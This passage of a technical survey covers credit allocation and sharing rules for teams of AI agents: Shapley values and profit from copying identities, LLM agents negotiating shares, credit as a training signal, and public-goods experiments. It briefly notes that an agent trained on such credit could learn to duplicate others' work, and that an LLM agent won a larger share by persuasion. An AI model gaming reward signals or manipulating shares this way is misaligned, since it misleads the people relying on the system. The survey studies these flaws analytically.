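The Shapley value also has a weakness, which is that an owner can gain by copying an agent. Suppose the owner of the first agent starts a second copy of it. Each of the three agents can now do the job alone, so each is first to join a third of the time and gets one third. The owner collects two thirds instead of one half, although the copy added nothing.

*Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) proves that this is a general problem. Whenever returns diminish as a group grows, and a copy adds nothing to a group that already has the original, running a second copy never lowers the owner's total Shapley value and often raises it. The paper compares the Shapley value with the Banzhaf value, which averages an agent's marginal contribution over all groups of other agents, weighting each group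 equally. In the two-agent case, copying has the following effects.

| Identities the owner runs | Owner's Shapley total | Rival's Shapley value | Owner's Banzhaf total | Rival's Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 1/5 | 1/4 | 1/16 |

Under the Banzhaf value, the owner gains nothing by making one copy and loses by making more. But the payments no longer add up to the pot, and one copy still halves the rival's payment. Scaling the payments up to use the whole pot would make copying profitable again, since three identical agents would each get a third.

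A designer can also try to work out which identities belong together. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, study this for people who sell training data. They prove that no rule can both pay exact Shapley values to the registered identities and remove the gain from using false names. The previous section's example of a painter who registered twice is enough to show this.

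Their rule therefore starts by linking submissions that look like copies into clusters. It treats each cluster as one player, keeps a standard version of its contents and calculates its payment. If the rule recognises the owner's two agents as one cluster, the owner and the rival again get half each. On artificial classification tasks, sellers who submitted duplicates or near-duplicates under several names earned 1.74 times their honest payment under the ordinary Shapley value and 0.96 times under the new rule.

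This would be harder to apply to agents because the rival can do the same job, so its work may look like another copy. If the rule puts all three identities in one cluster and pays each the same, the owner again receives two thirds. Measuring similarity also doesn't help when an owner splits its data into parts that do not overlap. Burnat and Davidson say the designer would then need other evidence, such as linked accounts or identity checks. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* deals with such splits, which it calls shell company attacks, but Burnat and Davidson note that it assumes the data itself stays the same.

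A cruder defence is to charge owners a fee for each extra identity. In the two-agent case, the second identity brings the owner another 1/6 of the pot, the third 1/12 and the fourth 1/20. A fee of 1/10 of the pot would leave only the second identity profitable, and a fee above 1/6 would make that unprofitable too. Honest owners who need several agents would also have to pay the fee.

False identities are already common in open agent markets. *AgentValve* (2026) cites a study of three blockchains that use ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents and recording their reputations. The study flagged 59.2–90.6% of reviewers as members of coordinated campaigns. They were inflating reputations rather than claiming shares of a reward, but a payment rule for the same markets would have to work even when owners can create identities just as easily.

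### Negotiated credit in teams of language models

In Shapley-Coop, self-interested language-model agents bargain over payments. Before acting, each agent considers whether its plan would help or harm the others, and asks for or offers compensation. After the task, the agents estimate what each contributed and negotiate the final shares.

Hua and colleagues first tested Shapley-Coop on an escape room with two agents. One must pull a lever and lose 1 so that the other can leave through a door and gain 10. Each agent's Shapley value is 4.5, so the agent that escapes should give the other 5.5. Agents using DeepSeek-v3 consistently failed without negotiation and succeeded only sometimes with ordinary negotiation. With the first stage of Shapley-Coop alone, they cooperated, but whichever agent secured an agreement first could take too much. The full procedure brought the payoffs close to the Shapley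 split.

In the second test, four heroes had ten turns to defeat a monster. An attack earned a hero 2 points, while healing a teammate or drawing the monster's attacks earned only 0.5, though the team needed both. At the easiest of three levels, teams with ordinary negotiation drew the monster's attacks once in three games, while Shapley-Coop teams did so 17 times. Judging by the damage totals, the ordinary negotiators lost all nine games across the three levels and the Shapley-Coop teams won eight. The Shapley-Coop teams' final shares were within 2.9 percentage points of the calculated Shapley shares, but the gaps reached 6.3 points when agents used only the first stage.

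The third test used ChatDev, a simulated software company, and did not compare the method with any other. Six agents, from chief executive to code reviewer, built a body-mass calculator and a painting app. Hua and colleagues compared the agents' shares with a benchmark, the weighted output measure described above. Three of the six shares fell within the benchmark's range for the calculator, and four did for the app. On the calculator, the chief technology officer and the programmer each got 25%, but the benchmark's maximum for the chief technology officer was 11.7% and its minimum for the programmer was 30.9%.

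It is doubtful that this bargaining rests much on Shapley values. The formula for the final stage averages one number, the loss if the agent left, over all possible groups, so it returns that same number, which is the difference reward. In the escape room it would credit each agent with 9 if neither could earn anything alone, though the pair earns only 9 in total. The negotiation therefore has to settle the actual shares, and persuasion may affect them. The programmer on the painting app argued, "Without me, no app exists," which any indispensable member of a team could say, and asked for 40% and got 35%.

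### Credit and blame as training signals

Credit can also guide training. In *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) propose a way to turn a team's single score into a training signal for each message, but they have not tested it. Their example is a team with a planner, an agent that queries a database and an analyst.

1. An evaluator scores the team's answer from 0, a failure, to 1.
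2. If the team succeeded, the system replays the task with different agents missing and calculates Shapley values. These add up to the score, and an agent that made the result worse gets a negative value.
3. A judge model labels each message +1, 0 or −1, depending on whether it furthered that agent's overall effect, good or bad. The labels determine how the agent's credit is spread over its messages.
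4. If the team failed, the system looks for the first error. Training then penalises harmful steps and rewards attempts at repair.

The last step differs from an earlier method for single models, which marks everything after the first error as invalid. In a team, that method would punish an agent for trying to fix another agent's mistake.

Under the Shapley value, two interchangeable agents each get half the credit, which contradicts Yang and colleagues' further claim that duplicating another agent's work earns almost none. An agent trained on this signal could learn to repeat another agent's query rather than contribute something the team lacks. The judge's labels would not necessarily prevent this, because they only divide an agent's credit among its messages and leave its total unchanged.

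### Reading credit off the workflow

Jiang, Zhu and Zhu's method, SLIC, measures contributions without replaying the task. It starts from the points that a grader awarded to the final answer and uses a language model to trace each one back through the messages that led to it. This produces a graph of which agents supplied, passed on or combined the information. SLIC then finds the smallest sets of agents that could support each point and calculates Shapley values from those sets.

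In one example, agent B finds the key evidence and agent E uses it to write the answer. Agent C rewrites the evidence, but E does not need the rewrite. B and E each get half the credit, and C gets nothing.

SLIC was tested on 50 medical questions from the HealthBench benchmark, with three agents that worked on separate parts of each answer. The reference was the exact Shapley value, calculated by running every possible group of the agents.

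| Method | Rank correlation with exact Shapley | Error | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley value | 1.000 | 0 | 95.9 |
| Removing one agent at a time | 0.575 | 15.08 | 54.8 |
| One overall verdict from a language model | 0.479 | 12.90 | 13.7 |
| SLIC | 0.814 | 6.61 | 13.7 |

This setting was favourable because the agents did not depend on each other, and the theory predicts that the two values agree in that case. SLIC's errors included missing that a point had two independent sources. In the two-agent case, that mistake would give one agent everything.

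A second experiment covered four more complex workflows, with 50 cases each. These had no correct answer to compare with, so Jiang and colleagues corrupted or removed each agent in turn and checked whether the team's score fell most for agents with high credit. The average rank correlation was 0.87 for medium and strong corruption, 0.81 for removal and 0.61 for weak corruption. Some agents contributed little content but could ruin the result when corrupted, because of their position in the workflow. An agent that earns little credit for a success may therefore still deserve much of the blame for a failure.

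### Cost, chance and the choice of score

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires scoring every possible group of agents, and the number of groups doubles with each extra agent, reaching 2^n for n agents. Designers therefore usually estimate the values from a sample of the orders in which agents could join. Halving the error takes four times as many sampled orders. Wu and Deng (2026) argue in *Computational Challenges in Token Economics* that Shapley-style methods still need approximations or special system design before they can run while a model is answering users.

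*SwarmHarness* (2026) describes a network of agents that uses this kind of sampling, then sets negative values to zero and scales the rest to add up to the pot. Suppose three agents have values of 6, 5 and −1 and the pot is 10. They receive 5.45, 4.55 and 0, so the damage done by the third agent reduces what the two useful agents receive. If no agent has a positive value, the system divides the credit equally.

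Language models add another source of error, because the same team can give different answers to the same question. When a designer removes an agent and runs the task again, the other agents may also respond differently by chance, so the change in score reflects both the removal and this random variation. Yang and colleagues would fix the random seeds to limit this. Jiang and colleagues found that the grader sometimes graded the same item differently, and left such items out of their main analysis.

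The score itself can favour the wrong agents. *AME* (Shi, Pei and colleagues, 2026) divides credit for AI-generated images among the owners of data, models and prompts. It scores each group of contributors by how closely the group's images resemble the final one. The similarity measure gives even unrelated images some points, so weak contributors earn credit for almost nothing. To correct this, *AME* cuts a contributor's weight in small groups to about 1% if it scores below 0.5 on its own. But the formula gives a base model zero on its own, because it cannot produce a relevant image without instructions, so the correction also applies to contributors that are valuable only in combination.

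Another choice is whether to subtract an agent's running costs from its contribution. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) bases credit on quality minus the cost of running each agent. If two agents each add 10 points of quality but cost 2 and 7 points to run, they get 8 and 3 points of credit. This makes sense when the team pays the running costs, but an owner who already pays to run their own agent would be charged twice.

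### Paying by contribution

In May 2026, Parallel, which sells web access for AI agents, launched Index, a platform that pays publishers according to the estimated Shapley value of their content in an agent's task (Parallel, 2026). Content earns more if it is hard to replace or if agents use it in more valuable work. Fortune (2026), itself a member, reports that the first partners include The Atlantic and the data company PitchBook, and that the system initially covers only agents using Parallel's own tools. By contrast, Cloudflare's Pay Per Crawl lets sites charge a flat price per request, whatever the agent does with the page.

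Parallel's announcement gives no formula for the estimate. Under an exact Shapley value, two sites with the same fact would split the credit for it equally, and a publisher that posted the fact on a second site of its own would raise its share from half to two thirds. Index would therefore need a way to recognise copies.

The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews* reports that Google has also been paying about 100 publishers based on how much their content contributes to AI answers. In *Making AI search smarter*, Conroy announced that Cloudflare plans to pay creators when AI search uses their work.

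Payments like these also affect who takes part. Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Compensation Design*, study a platform with a fixed budget and contributors who each know their own costs and decide whether to join. The platform sees who joined and what the group is worth, but not the costs. They compare two rules:

Shapley payment_i = budget × Shapley value_i / value of the group

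marginal payment_i = budget × loss if i left / value of the group.

This analysis assumes diminishing returns, so the marginal payments never exceed the budget. A stable outcome, in which no one wants to join or leave, may not exist under the Shapley rule. One always exists under the marginal rule if every contributor's cost is below the budget. If no cost exceeds a tenth of the budget, any such outcome gives the platform at least 47% of the value it could have bought if it had known all the costs. This guarantee approaches one half as each cost becomes tiny compared with the budget, and no fixed rule that ignores costs can guarantee more than half.

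Suppose the budget is 100 and taking part costs each of the two interchangeable agents 10. Under the Shapley rule, both join and receive 50 each, although the platform needs only one. Under the marginal rule, both would receive zero if they joined, so one leaves and the other earns the full 100. If the remaining agent's owner added a copy, the owner would lose that 100, because the platform would need neither copy. The marginal rule therefore discourages duplicated work and copying, but one of two equally capable agents gets 100 and the other nothing, depending on which stays.

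## Which sharing rule keeps agents contributing?

Even when a group can measure contributions, its members will keep contributing only if the sharing rule makes it worthwhile. In a public goods game with four players and a multiplier of 1.6, each coin contributed becomes 1.6 coins. Under equal division, each player receives a quarter of that, so the contributor gets back 0.4 and loses 0.6. Under proportional reward, the contributor gets back the full 1.6 and gains 0.6. The group gains 0.6 under either rule. With n players, a player gains by contributing under equal division only if the multiplier is larger than n, and under proportional reward whenever it is larger than 1.

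This favors proportional reward, but the rule works less well when players start with unequal resources, and worse still when an agent can contribute only from what it received in the previous round.

### Rich and poor players

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, had people play this game online in groups of four. In every round, one player received 10 coins and the other three received the same smaller amount, such as 2 or 4 (in some groups everyone received 10). Players kept whatever they did not contribute. The experiment compared three rules, with names from political philosophy. The strict egalitarian rule is equal division, and the libertarian rule is proportional reward. The liberal egalitarian rule pays players according to the fraction of their coins that they contributed:

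share_i = pot × (c_i / e_i) / (c_1/e_1 + … + c_4/e_4),

where e_i is the number of coins player i received at the start of the round. The idea is that people should answer for their choices but not for their starting means.

Suppose the players receive 10, 2, 2 and 2 coins and contribute everything. The pot is then 25.6.

| Rule | Rich player ends with | Each poorer player ends with |
|---|---|---|
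| Nobody contributes | 10 | 2 |
| Equal division | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Proportional reward | 16 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 6.4 | 6.4 |

Proportional reward makes everyone better off, but the rich player still ends up with five times as much as each of the others. The liberal egalitarian rule gives the poorer players a strong reason to contribute, since each of them turns 2 coins into 6.4, but the rich player would do better to keep all 10 coins.

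People behaved much as one would expect from this arithmetic. In the first experiment, with 756 participants, contributions fell over ten rounds under equal division and rose under proportional reward. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the poorer players quickly learned to contribute, but the rich player's contributions stayed flat and were lower when the other players were poorer.

### A rule trained to win votes

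Koster and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to search for a rule that players would prefer. They first trained neural networks on records of human games to contribute roughly as people did. These simulated players voted for whichever rule paid them more relative to their starting coins. A second network set the payments, and its training reward depended on how many of these votes it won. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews similar attempts to design auctions and taxes.

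The rule this training produced also paid players by contribution relative to starting coins, but it was much harsher on low contributors. A player who put in less than about half of its coins got almost nothing back.

New groups of people played ten rounds under this rule and ten under a rival, then voted on which to play again for money. Each rule's chance of being chosen equaled its share of the group's four votes, so nobody could gain by voting strategically. About 4,800 people took part in the first three experiments, and another 244 voted in a fourth.

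| Rival rule | Voters | Voted for the learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 776 | 66% |
| Proportional reward | 740 | 61% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 1,744 | 55% |
| Learned from purely self-interested simulated players | 736 | 57% |
| Payments set by human referees | 244 | 62% |

The liberal egalitarian rule was the strongest of the three traditional alternatives to the learned rule. In the most unequal groups, the two did about equally well, with the learned rule winning 47% of the votes. When all four players started with 10 coins, the learned rule won 64.5%. With equal starting coins, the liberal egalitarian formula gives exactly the same payments as proportional reward, so the learned rule most likely led because it treated low contributors more harshly.

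The fourth rival rule failed when it favoured the majority. Koster and colleagues trained it in the same way, but on simulated players that only maximised their own earnings. When starting coins were unequal, it paid mainly the three poorer players, who held three of the four votes. The rich player soon stopped contributing, and everyone earned less. When starting coins were equal, the two learned rules were about equally popular.

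The human referees were 61 former players who trained for about an hour and earned £2 per vote. They paid players less according to their contributions than the learned rule did. In particular, they gave too little to poorer players who had contributed most of what they had.

These votes measure a rule's popularity, which is not quite the same as its ability to keep people contributing. Three of the four voters in an unequal group were poor, which favors any rule based on relative contribution. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that majority voting can neglect minorities, and suggest adding protections for them to the training objective.

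### When agents can only give what they receive

In the voting study, players received new coins in every round, so one bad round did no lasting damage. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), four players instead depend on a common pool, so losses can carry over between rounds. The pool starts at its maximum of 200 units. In each round a planner, which may be a fixed formula or a trained network, offers each player some of the pool. Each player returns as much of its offer as it likes and keeps the rest as earnings. Returned units grow by 40%, and the game ends early if the pool runs out.

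To keep the pool full, the players must return 1/1.4 of what they receive, or about 71%. They can then keep about 57 units between them every round. But each player earns more in the current round by returning less.

The experiment's basic rules mix equal and proportional offers:

offer_i = w × R/4 + (1 − w) × R × c_i / (c_1 + c_2 + c_3 + c_4),

where R is the current pool and c_i is what player i returned in the previous round. The first round's offers are always equal. After that, w = 1 gives equal division, w = 0 gives proportional reward, and w = 0.5 is halfway between.

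*Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, includes a sample round that shows how quickly a pool can shrink. Four players are each offered 50 units from a pool of 200, and they return 14, 0, 0 and 28. The 42 returned units grow to 58.8, so the pool loses 71% of its value in one round.

| Returned last round | Equal (w = 1) | Mixed (w = 0.5) | Proportional (w = 0) |
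|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14.7 | 17.2 | 19.6 |
| 0 | 14.7 | 7.4 | 0 |
| 0 | 14.7 | 7.4 | 0 |
| 28 | 14.7 | 27.0 | 39.2 |

Under equal division, the two players who kept everything receive as much as the one who returned 28. Under proportional reward, those two receive nothing, so they have nothing to return in the next round and again receive nothing. A single round of keeping everything therefore excludes a player for the rest of the game. This is a poverty trap, in which low reward reduces an agent's capacity to contribute and its low contribution keeps its reward low.

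Players can also fall into this trap gradually. Suppose two players start with equal offers, and one always returns 80% while the other always returns 60%. Under proportional reward, the ratio between their offers grows by a third every round. After ten rounds it is about 18 to 1, even though the second player has never stopped contributing. Players in the experiment could return only whole units, so anyone whose offer fell below 1 could not return anything.

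### What happened under each rule

The first experiment with this game had 640 participants in 160 groups, with 40 groups for each of the three fixed rules and 40 for a learned planner. Games lasted up to 40 rounds, but the players did not know this number. They could not talk to or punish one another. The Gini coefficient in the table measures inequality. It is 0 when everyone has the same and approaches 1 when one player has everything.

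| Rule | Games that lasted 40 rounds | All four players still active at the end | Gini coefficient of earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% | about 0.1 |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% | about 0.1 |
| Proportional | 60% | none | just under 0.4 |
| Learned planner | 65% | over half of the games that lasted | just over 0.2 |

Equal offers usually made the pool collapse quickly. The Gini coefficient in these games was low mostly because all the players earned little. Proportional offers kept the pool going much more often, but it survived only when some players dropped out. In one simulated game, three players dropped out early and the fourth kept the pool going alone. That player no longer faced a social dilemma, since nobody else could draw on the pool.

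Koster and colleagues trained the planner much as the earlier vote-winning rule had been trained. They recorded 537 human games, trained networks to imitate the players, and then trained the planner to maximise the simulated players' total earnings. With real people, earnings were about 150% higher under the planner than under proportional reward, and the Gini coefficient was lower. The planner did not keep the pool going significantly longer than proportional reward over 40 rounds. Its advantage in this experiment was associated with more players staying active. In longer simulated games, the pool lasted an average of 271 rounds under the planner, 105 under proportional reward and 32 under equal division, though individual games varied widely.

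Although the planner was not trained to promote equality, among its games that lasted to the end, those with higher earnings also tended to be more equal. Under proportional reward, higher earnings went with more inequality. However, when Koster and colleagues added a penalty for inequality to a later planner's objective, simulated games became more equal but total earnings fell.

The planner's offers depended heavily on the size of the pool. When the pool was low, the planner favoured players who were likely to replenish it, and it shared more equally as the pool grew. Koster and colleagues checked this by giving the planner false figures for the pool. When the figure was a tenth of the true amount, the planner's offers were about as unequal as those of the proportional rule, and when the figure was too high, the offers became more equal.

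It also excluded players who returned little, but usually for only one to five rounds. It then made them a fairly generous offer, which gave them enough to start contributing again. Under proportional reward, by contrast, a player who had returned nothing could never come back.

### A simpler rule that works almost as well

The planner is a neural network with a memory, so its offers are hard to explain to the people who receive them. Koster and colleagues therefore looked for a formula that would behave similarly. They kept the mixture of equal and proportional offers but let w depend on the pool:

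w = (R/200)^k.

Of the many values of k tried on the simulated players, k = 22 gave the highest earnings. An exponent this large keeps the rule almost purely proportional until the pool is nearly full, as the following values show.

| Pool | Weight on equal division, w | Offer to a player who returned nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | 0.007 | 0.3 |
| 180 | 0.10 | 4.4 |
| 190 | 0.32 | 15.4 |
| 200 | 1 | 50 |

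When the pool holds 160 units, the rule offers an excluded player less than one unit, so the player still cannot contribute. At 190 units, the player receives 15 and can take part again. If the rule shared equally any earlier, returning players would get too little to contribute much, and the offers would slow the pool's recovery. The formula thus excludes players temporarily without recording who misbehaved.

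A second experiment compared this formula with proportional reward and the learned planner, using 40 groups for each. The formula and the planner both produced higher earnings than proportional reward and kept more players active. Earnings under the formula did not differ significantly from those under the planner, and inequality, measured by the Gini coefficient, was lower. For a third experiment, Koster and colleagues trained a new planner on data from 990 games and tested it against the formula, using 80 groups for each. The new planner produced higher earnings, but the formula again produced less inequality.

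Players clearly preferred the formula, rating it fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging contributions. Part of this preference may come from the instructions, which explained how the formula worked but described only the planner's goal. The planner also sometimes excluded people who had just returned a substantial amount, which must have been hard for them to understand.

A fourth experiment tested whether proportional reward fails only because people don't know how much they can safely keep. In it, 80 groups played three games in a row, and players under proportional reward read that the pool would last indefinitely if everyone kept 29% of each offer. Their earnings still fell from the first game to the third, while earnings under the new planner rose.

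All the participants in these experiments were from Britain and the United States. The planner also had more control than the manager of a typical common-pool resource, because it decided how much each player could take. A fishery, for instance, would need enforceable quotas before anyone could apply such a rule.

### Many overlapping pools

Agents often belong to several groups at once. In *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, Oin, Zou and Wang (2026) simulate 50 agents on a network. Each agent is at the centre of a pool that it shares with its neighbours, so an agent with four links takes part in five pools. To contribute at all, it must put at least 1 unit into each pool, or 5 in total. The pools grow by 50%, up to a limit, and a sharing rule divides each one among its members. Agents also pay upkeep every round and tend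 to copy neighbours who earn more.

This model explicitly includes the poverty trap. Under proportional reward, an agent that contributes nothing receives nothing. If it has four links and starts with 20 units, upkeep reduces its stock to 15.2, 10.6, 6.3 and then 2.2 over four rounds. It then has less than the 5 units it needs to contribute, so it can't contribute even if it would otherwise copy a successful neighbour.

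Equal division again led to collapse. Under proportional reward, only about half the agents contributed in the long run, and the Gini coefficient rose to about 0.65. On networks where a few agents have many links, a learned planner raised the share of contributors to nearly 100% over 200 rounds, and the Gini coefficient was about 0.3.

Oin and colleagues then approximated the planner by a mixture of equal division, proportional reward and a payment to the agent at the centre of the pool. On networks where every agent has the same number of links, proportional reward had a weight of 87–99% except in the poorest neighbourhoods, where it fell to 55% and the weight of equal division rose to 40%. This differs from the single-pool formula, which shares equally only when resources are plentiful. The difference may be because four people sharing one pool can rely on a strong contributor to refill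 it, while a poor neighbourhood on a network can lose all its contributors at once. The mixture fitted the planner least well in the poorest neighbourhoods, so the 40% is only a rough estimate.

On uneven networks, the best rule also depended on how many links an agent had:

- For agents with two links, the rule sometimes left a large part of the pool with the agent at its centre, up to 47%, which helped poorly connected agents stay able to contribute.
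- For agents with three to six links, it was almost entirely proportional.
- For agents with seven or more, it gave equal division a weight of up to 32%, which spread resources from the best-connected agents to their neighbours.

On new networks and over 20,000 rounds, this simpler rule kept contributions high on all four network types, while the results of the planner it came from deteriorated on two of them. Under the rule, the Gini coefficient was about 0.28 on the most uneven network type, almost exactly what equal division would give if every agent always contributed. Even with equal division and full contribution, better-connected agents end up richer because they draw on more pools.

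The network study does not independently support rules that depend on the size of the pool, because the planner was trained partly by imitating hand-written rules, including a version of the single-pool formula. Seven of eight training runs succeeded when the planner had all of these rules to imitate. Every run failed when it had none of them, or only equal and proportional sharing. The agents also followed a fixed copying formula, so people or language models might respond differently.

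Equal sharing does not always discourage cooperation. In *Local Wealth Redistribution Promotes Cooperation in Multiagent Systems* (Pinheiro and Santos, 2018), agents play a two-player dilemma with each neighbour, then pay a tax on their earnings above a threshold. A group of other agents splits each agent's tax equally. Suppose two cooperators earn 1 each, two defectors earn 0 each, and when a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 1.5 and the cooperator loses 0.5. A 60% tax on earnings above 0.5 moves 0.6 from the defector to the cooperator, so they end with 0.9 and 0.1. Cooperating then earns more than defecting, whatever the other player does. With a tax rate below 50%, defecting against a cooperator would still earn more than cooperating.

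One tax takes away part of what defectors gain by exploiting others, which equal division of a joint pot does not do. In simulations with 1,000 agents, this tax sustained cooperation in games where only defection had survived before. It worked best when an agent's direct neighbours received the money.

### Proportional shares without a planner

So far, someone outside the group has set the rule. In *On the evolutionary origins of equity*, Debove, Baumard and André (2017) asked whether self-interested agents would arrive at proportional shares by themselves if they could choose their partners. The simulation has 500 agents that work in pairs. Some agents produce 1 unit per unit of time and others produce 2, and a pair's output is the sum of what its two members produce. Each agent inherits the shares it would offer to each kind of partner and the smallest shares it would accept.

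The simulation runs as follows.

1. Two unpaired agents meet at random, and chance decides which of them sets the division.
2. The other agent knows what it would be offered, and accepts or refuses.
3. If it accepts, they work together until the pair splits up. If it refuses, both go back to looking for a partner.
4. At the end of their lives, agents leave offspring in proportion to what they earned. The offspring inherit their parent's offers and demands, with occasional random changes, but not its productivity.

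All agents start out offering nothing and accepting anything. When new partners are easy to find, offers rise over the generations until they match contributions. A more productive agent working with a less productive one ends up with 66% of the product, which is about the share it produces. Two equally productive agents split the product in half. Proportional shares also evolve when agents differ in how much time they put in, and when small neural networks set the offers for a continuous range of productivities.

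The least an agent should accept from a partner depends on what it could earn with someone else. Two of the more productive agents make 4 units together, or 2 each, so neither should accept less than 2 from anyone else. Two of the less productive agents make 1 each, so they should not accept less than 1. A mixed pair makes 3 units, which is exactly enough to give the more productive agent 2 and the other 1. An agent that offers less loses its partner, and one that offers more gives up earnings unnecessarily, so the most generous agents do not win.

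This result depends on the pair's output being a simple sum. If the mixed pair worked better together and made 3.6 units, the agents would still need only 2 and 1 to stay, leaving 0.6 to divide. A proportional split of 2.4 and 1.2 would keep both agents in the pair, but so would 2.6 and 1 or 2 and 1.6. Partner choice would then rule out some splits but still leave a range of possible ones.

When agents lose a lot by changing partners, proportional shares do not evolve. The agent that sets the division keeps most of the product, even if it produced less than half of it, because the other would lose too much by refusing, much as in the ultimatum game. In these simulations, agents that changed partners lost time. An average partnership lasted 100 units of time in a life of 500. An unpaired agent met someone after an average of half a unit at the fastest meeting rate and ten lifetimes at the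 slowest.

Software agents can often change partners quickly, which should favour proportional shares. An agent that can find work only through one platform is in the opposite position, because leaving means losing access to every other partner. Debove and colleagues also assume that agents always know what a partner will offer. Fake reviews, already common in open agent markets, would weaken this assumption, because an agent with a false reputation for fair offers could keep attracting partners.

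### Unequal means and unequal ability

Payment by relative contribution handles unequal starting budgets best when the planner knows those budgets. The experimenters in the voting study knew how many coins each player had, but a software agent could understate its budget. Suppose the agent with 10 coins claims to have only 2 and contributes those 2, while the other three agents contribute their 2 coins each. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, it gets a quarter of a pot of 12.8, or 3.2, and ends with 11.2 including the 8 coins it hid. If it had declared and contributed all 10, it would have ended with 6.4. It could end with 16 by posing as five agents with 2 coins each and contributing them all. The rule therefore needs verified budgets as well as verified identities.

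Neither of the Koster studies varied ability. A returned unit grew at the same rate whoever gave it, so a designer cannot learn from these experiments how to treat an agent that turns the same computing budget into twice as much useful work. Debove and colleagues varied ability, but their agents could always produce, however little they had earned before, and so could not fall into a poverty trap. None of these studies combines unequal ability with a need for resources in order to contribute.

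The combination could easily arise if agents pay for their own computing time out of what they earn, as they might in the virtual markets that Tomašev and colleagues propose. Suppose each job requires 5 units of computing. An agent that fails one job and has 4 units left cannot attempt another, even if it is usually the best in the group. An agent whose owner tops up its budget avoids this trap, so the risk depends as much on how the system handles money as on the sharing rule.

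A designer could prevent such lockouts by guaranteeing every agent enough to attempt another job. A permanent guarantee would bring back some of the free riding seen under equal division. The single-pool formula limits this support by making excluded agents wait until the group has enough resources to readmit them.

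## What happens when learning agents are made to dislike inequality?

A designer who cannot set the sharing rule can still change what each agent tries to maximise. The usual choice is inequity aversion, a preference under which an agent loses utility when it has less, or more, than others. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt gave it a formula in 1999:

U_i = x_i − α_i/(n − 1) × Σ max(x_j − x_i, 0) − β_i/(n − 1) × Σ max(x_i − x_j, 0).

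x_i is agent i's payoff, n is the number of agents, and both sums run over all the other agents. The weight α sets how much an agent minds having less than others, and β sets how much it minds having more. Fehr and Schmidt argued that most people mind being behind more than being ahead, so α is normally larger than β, though later evidence on this is mixed. β should lie between 0 and 1, since an agent with β above 1 would destroy some of its own payoff to be less far ahead.

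In the earlier public goods game with four players, a lone free rider ends with 32.5 coins and the contributors with 22.5 each. If α is 0.6 and β is 0.3 for every player, the free rider's utility is 32.5 − 0.3 × 10 = 29.5, so it would do better to contribute, which would leave everyone with 30. The same is true for any β above 0.25.

With these weights, inequity aversion can keep a cooperating group together, but it cannot start cooperation or sustain it when one member is selfish. If one selfish player always keeps its coins, each of the other three gets a utility of 20.5 by contributing and 23 by keeping its coins too. Once a second player stops contributing, the rest have even more reason to stop. If nobody contributes, each player has a utility of 10, and a player that starts contributing alone drops to 1.5.

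### Homo Egualis and priority awareness

Game theorists call an agent with this utility function Homo Egualis. De Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck (2008), in *Artificial agents learning human fairness*, gave the function to simple learning agents that played the ultimatum game with a sum of 100. Each agent kept a bell curve of possible demands. In each round it tried the middle of the curve and one random draw from it, then shifted the curve towards whichever demand brought more utility.

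The responder refuses any split that would give it negative utility. Solving the formula for two players, it accepts if

x_2 ≥ α/(1 + 2α) × the sum to be divided.

For α = 0.6 the minimum acceptable offer is 27.3, and it never exceeds half the total, however large α becomes. Giving away one unit reduces the proposer's payoff by 1 and its lead by 2, so the proposer shares equally if its β is above 0.5 and otherwise keeps as much as the responder will accept.

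| Proposer's β | Can the responder refuse? | Predicted split | Average learned split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | No | 50 / 50 | 50.1 / 49.9 |
| 0.3 | No | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| 0.3 | Yes | 72.7 / 27.3 | 72.3 / 27.7 |

The agents learned what the formula predicts. This is not quite what people do, since human proposers offer about 40% on average.

In larger groups, the worst-off agent accepts a smaller fraction of an equal share. With ten agents and the same α, it accepts 4 out of 100, where an equal share is 10. In a three-agent version, the first two agents learned to take 41 each and left 18 for the last.

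Learning also failed easily, because a demand that is slightly too high leaves everyone with nothing, and the learner can't tell whether to raise or lower it. When De Jong and colleagues had two agents name their demands at the same time, no run held on to a valid split at first, but every run succeeded once they added a rule that lowers an agent's demand after a complete failure.

Inequity aversion treats all agents as having equal claims, but people do not always do so. Someone who pays for priority mail expects it to arrive sooner, and wealth affected the offers in the earlier survey on splitting money. People also accept less from poorer opponents. De Jong and colleagues call this priority awareness. Their 2008 learning agents did not have it, and the Fehr–Schmidt function does not account for it, since a gap of 10 counts the same whoever is ahead.

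*Human-inspired computational fairness* (De Jong and Tuyls, 2010) then built the function into a more general model. An agent compares its utility from an interaction with what it would have had by staying out. If the interaction leaves it worse off, the agent counts as exploited, and it may punish the others or refuse to deal with them again. An interaction is fair if no more than a chosen fraction of the agents are exploited. This partly answers the problem of the selfish member, because when others turn down unfair splits, even agents that do not care about fairness do worse by being greedy.

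### Cleanup and Harvest

In the ultimatum game, all payoffs arrive at once. In longer tasks, one agent may eat an apple now and another a few steps later, and comparing their rewards at a single moment would show a large gap where there is almost none. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, therefore compared running totals that fade over time:

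e_i(t) = γλ × e_i(t − 1) + r_i(t),

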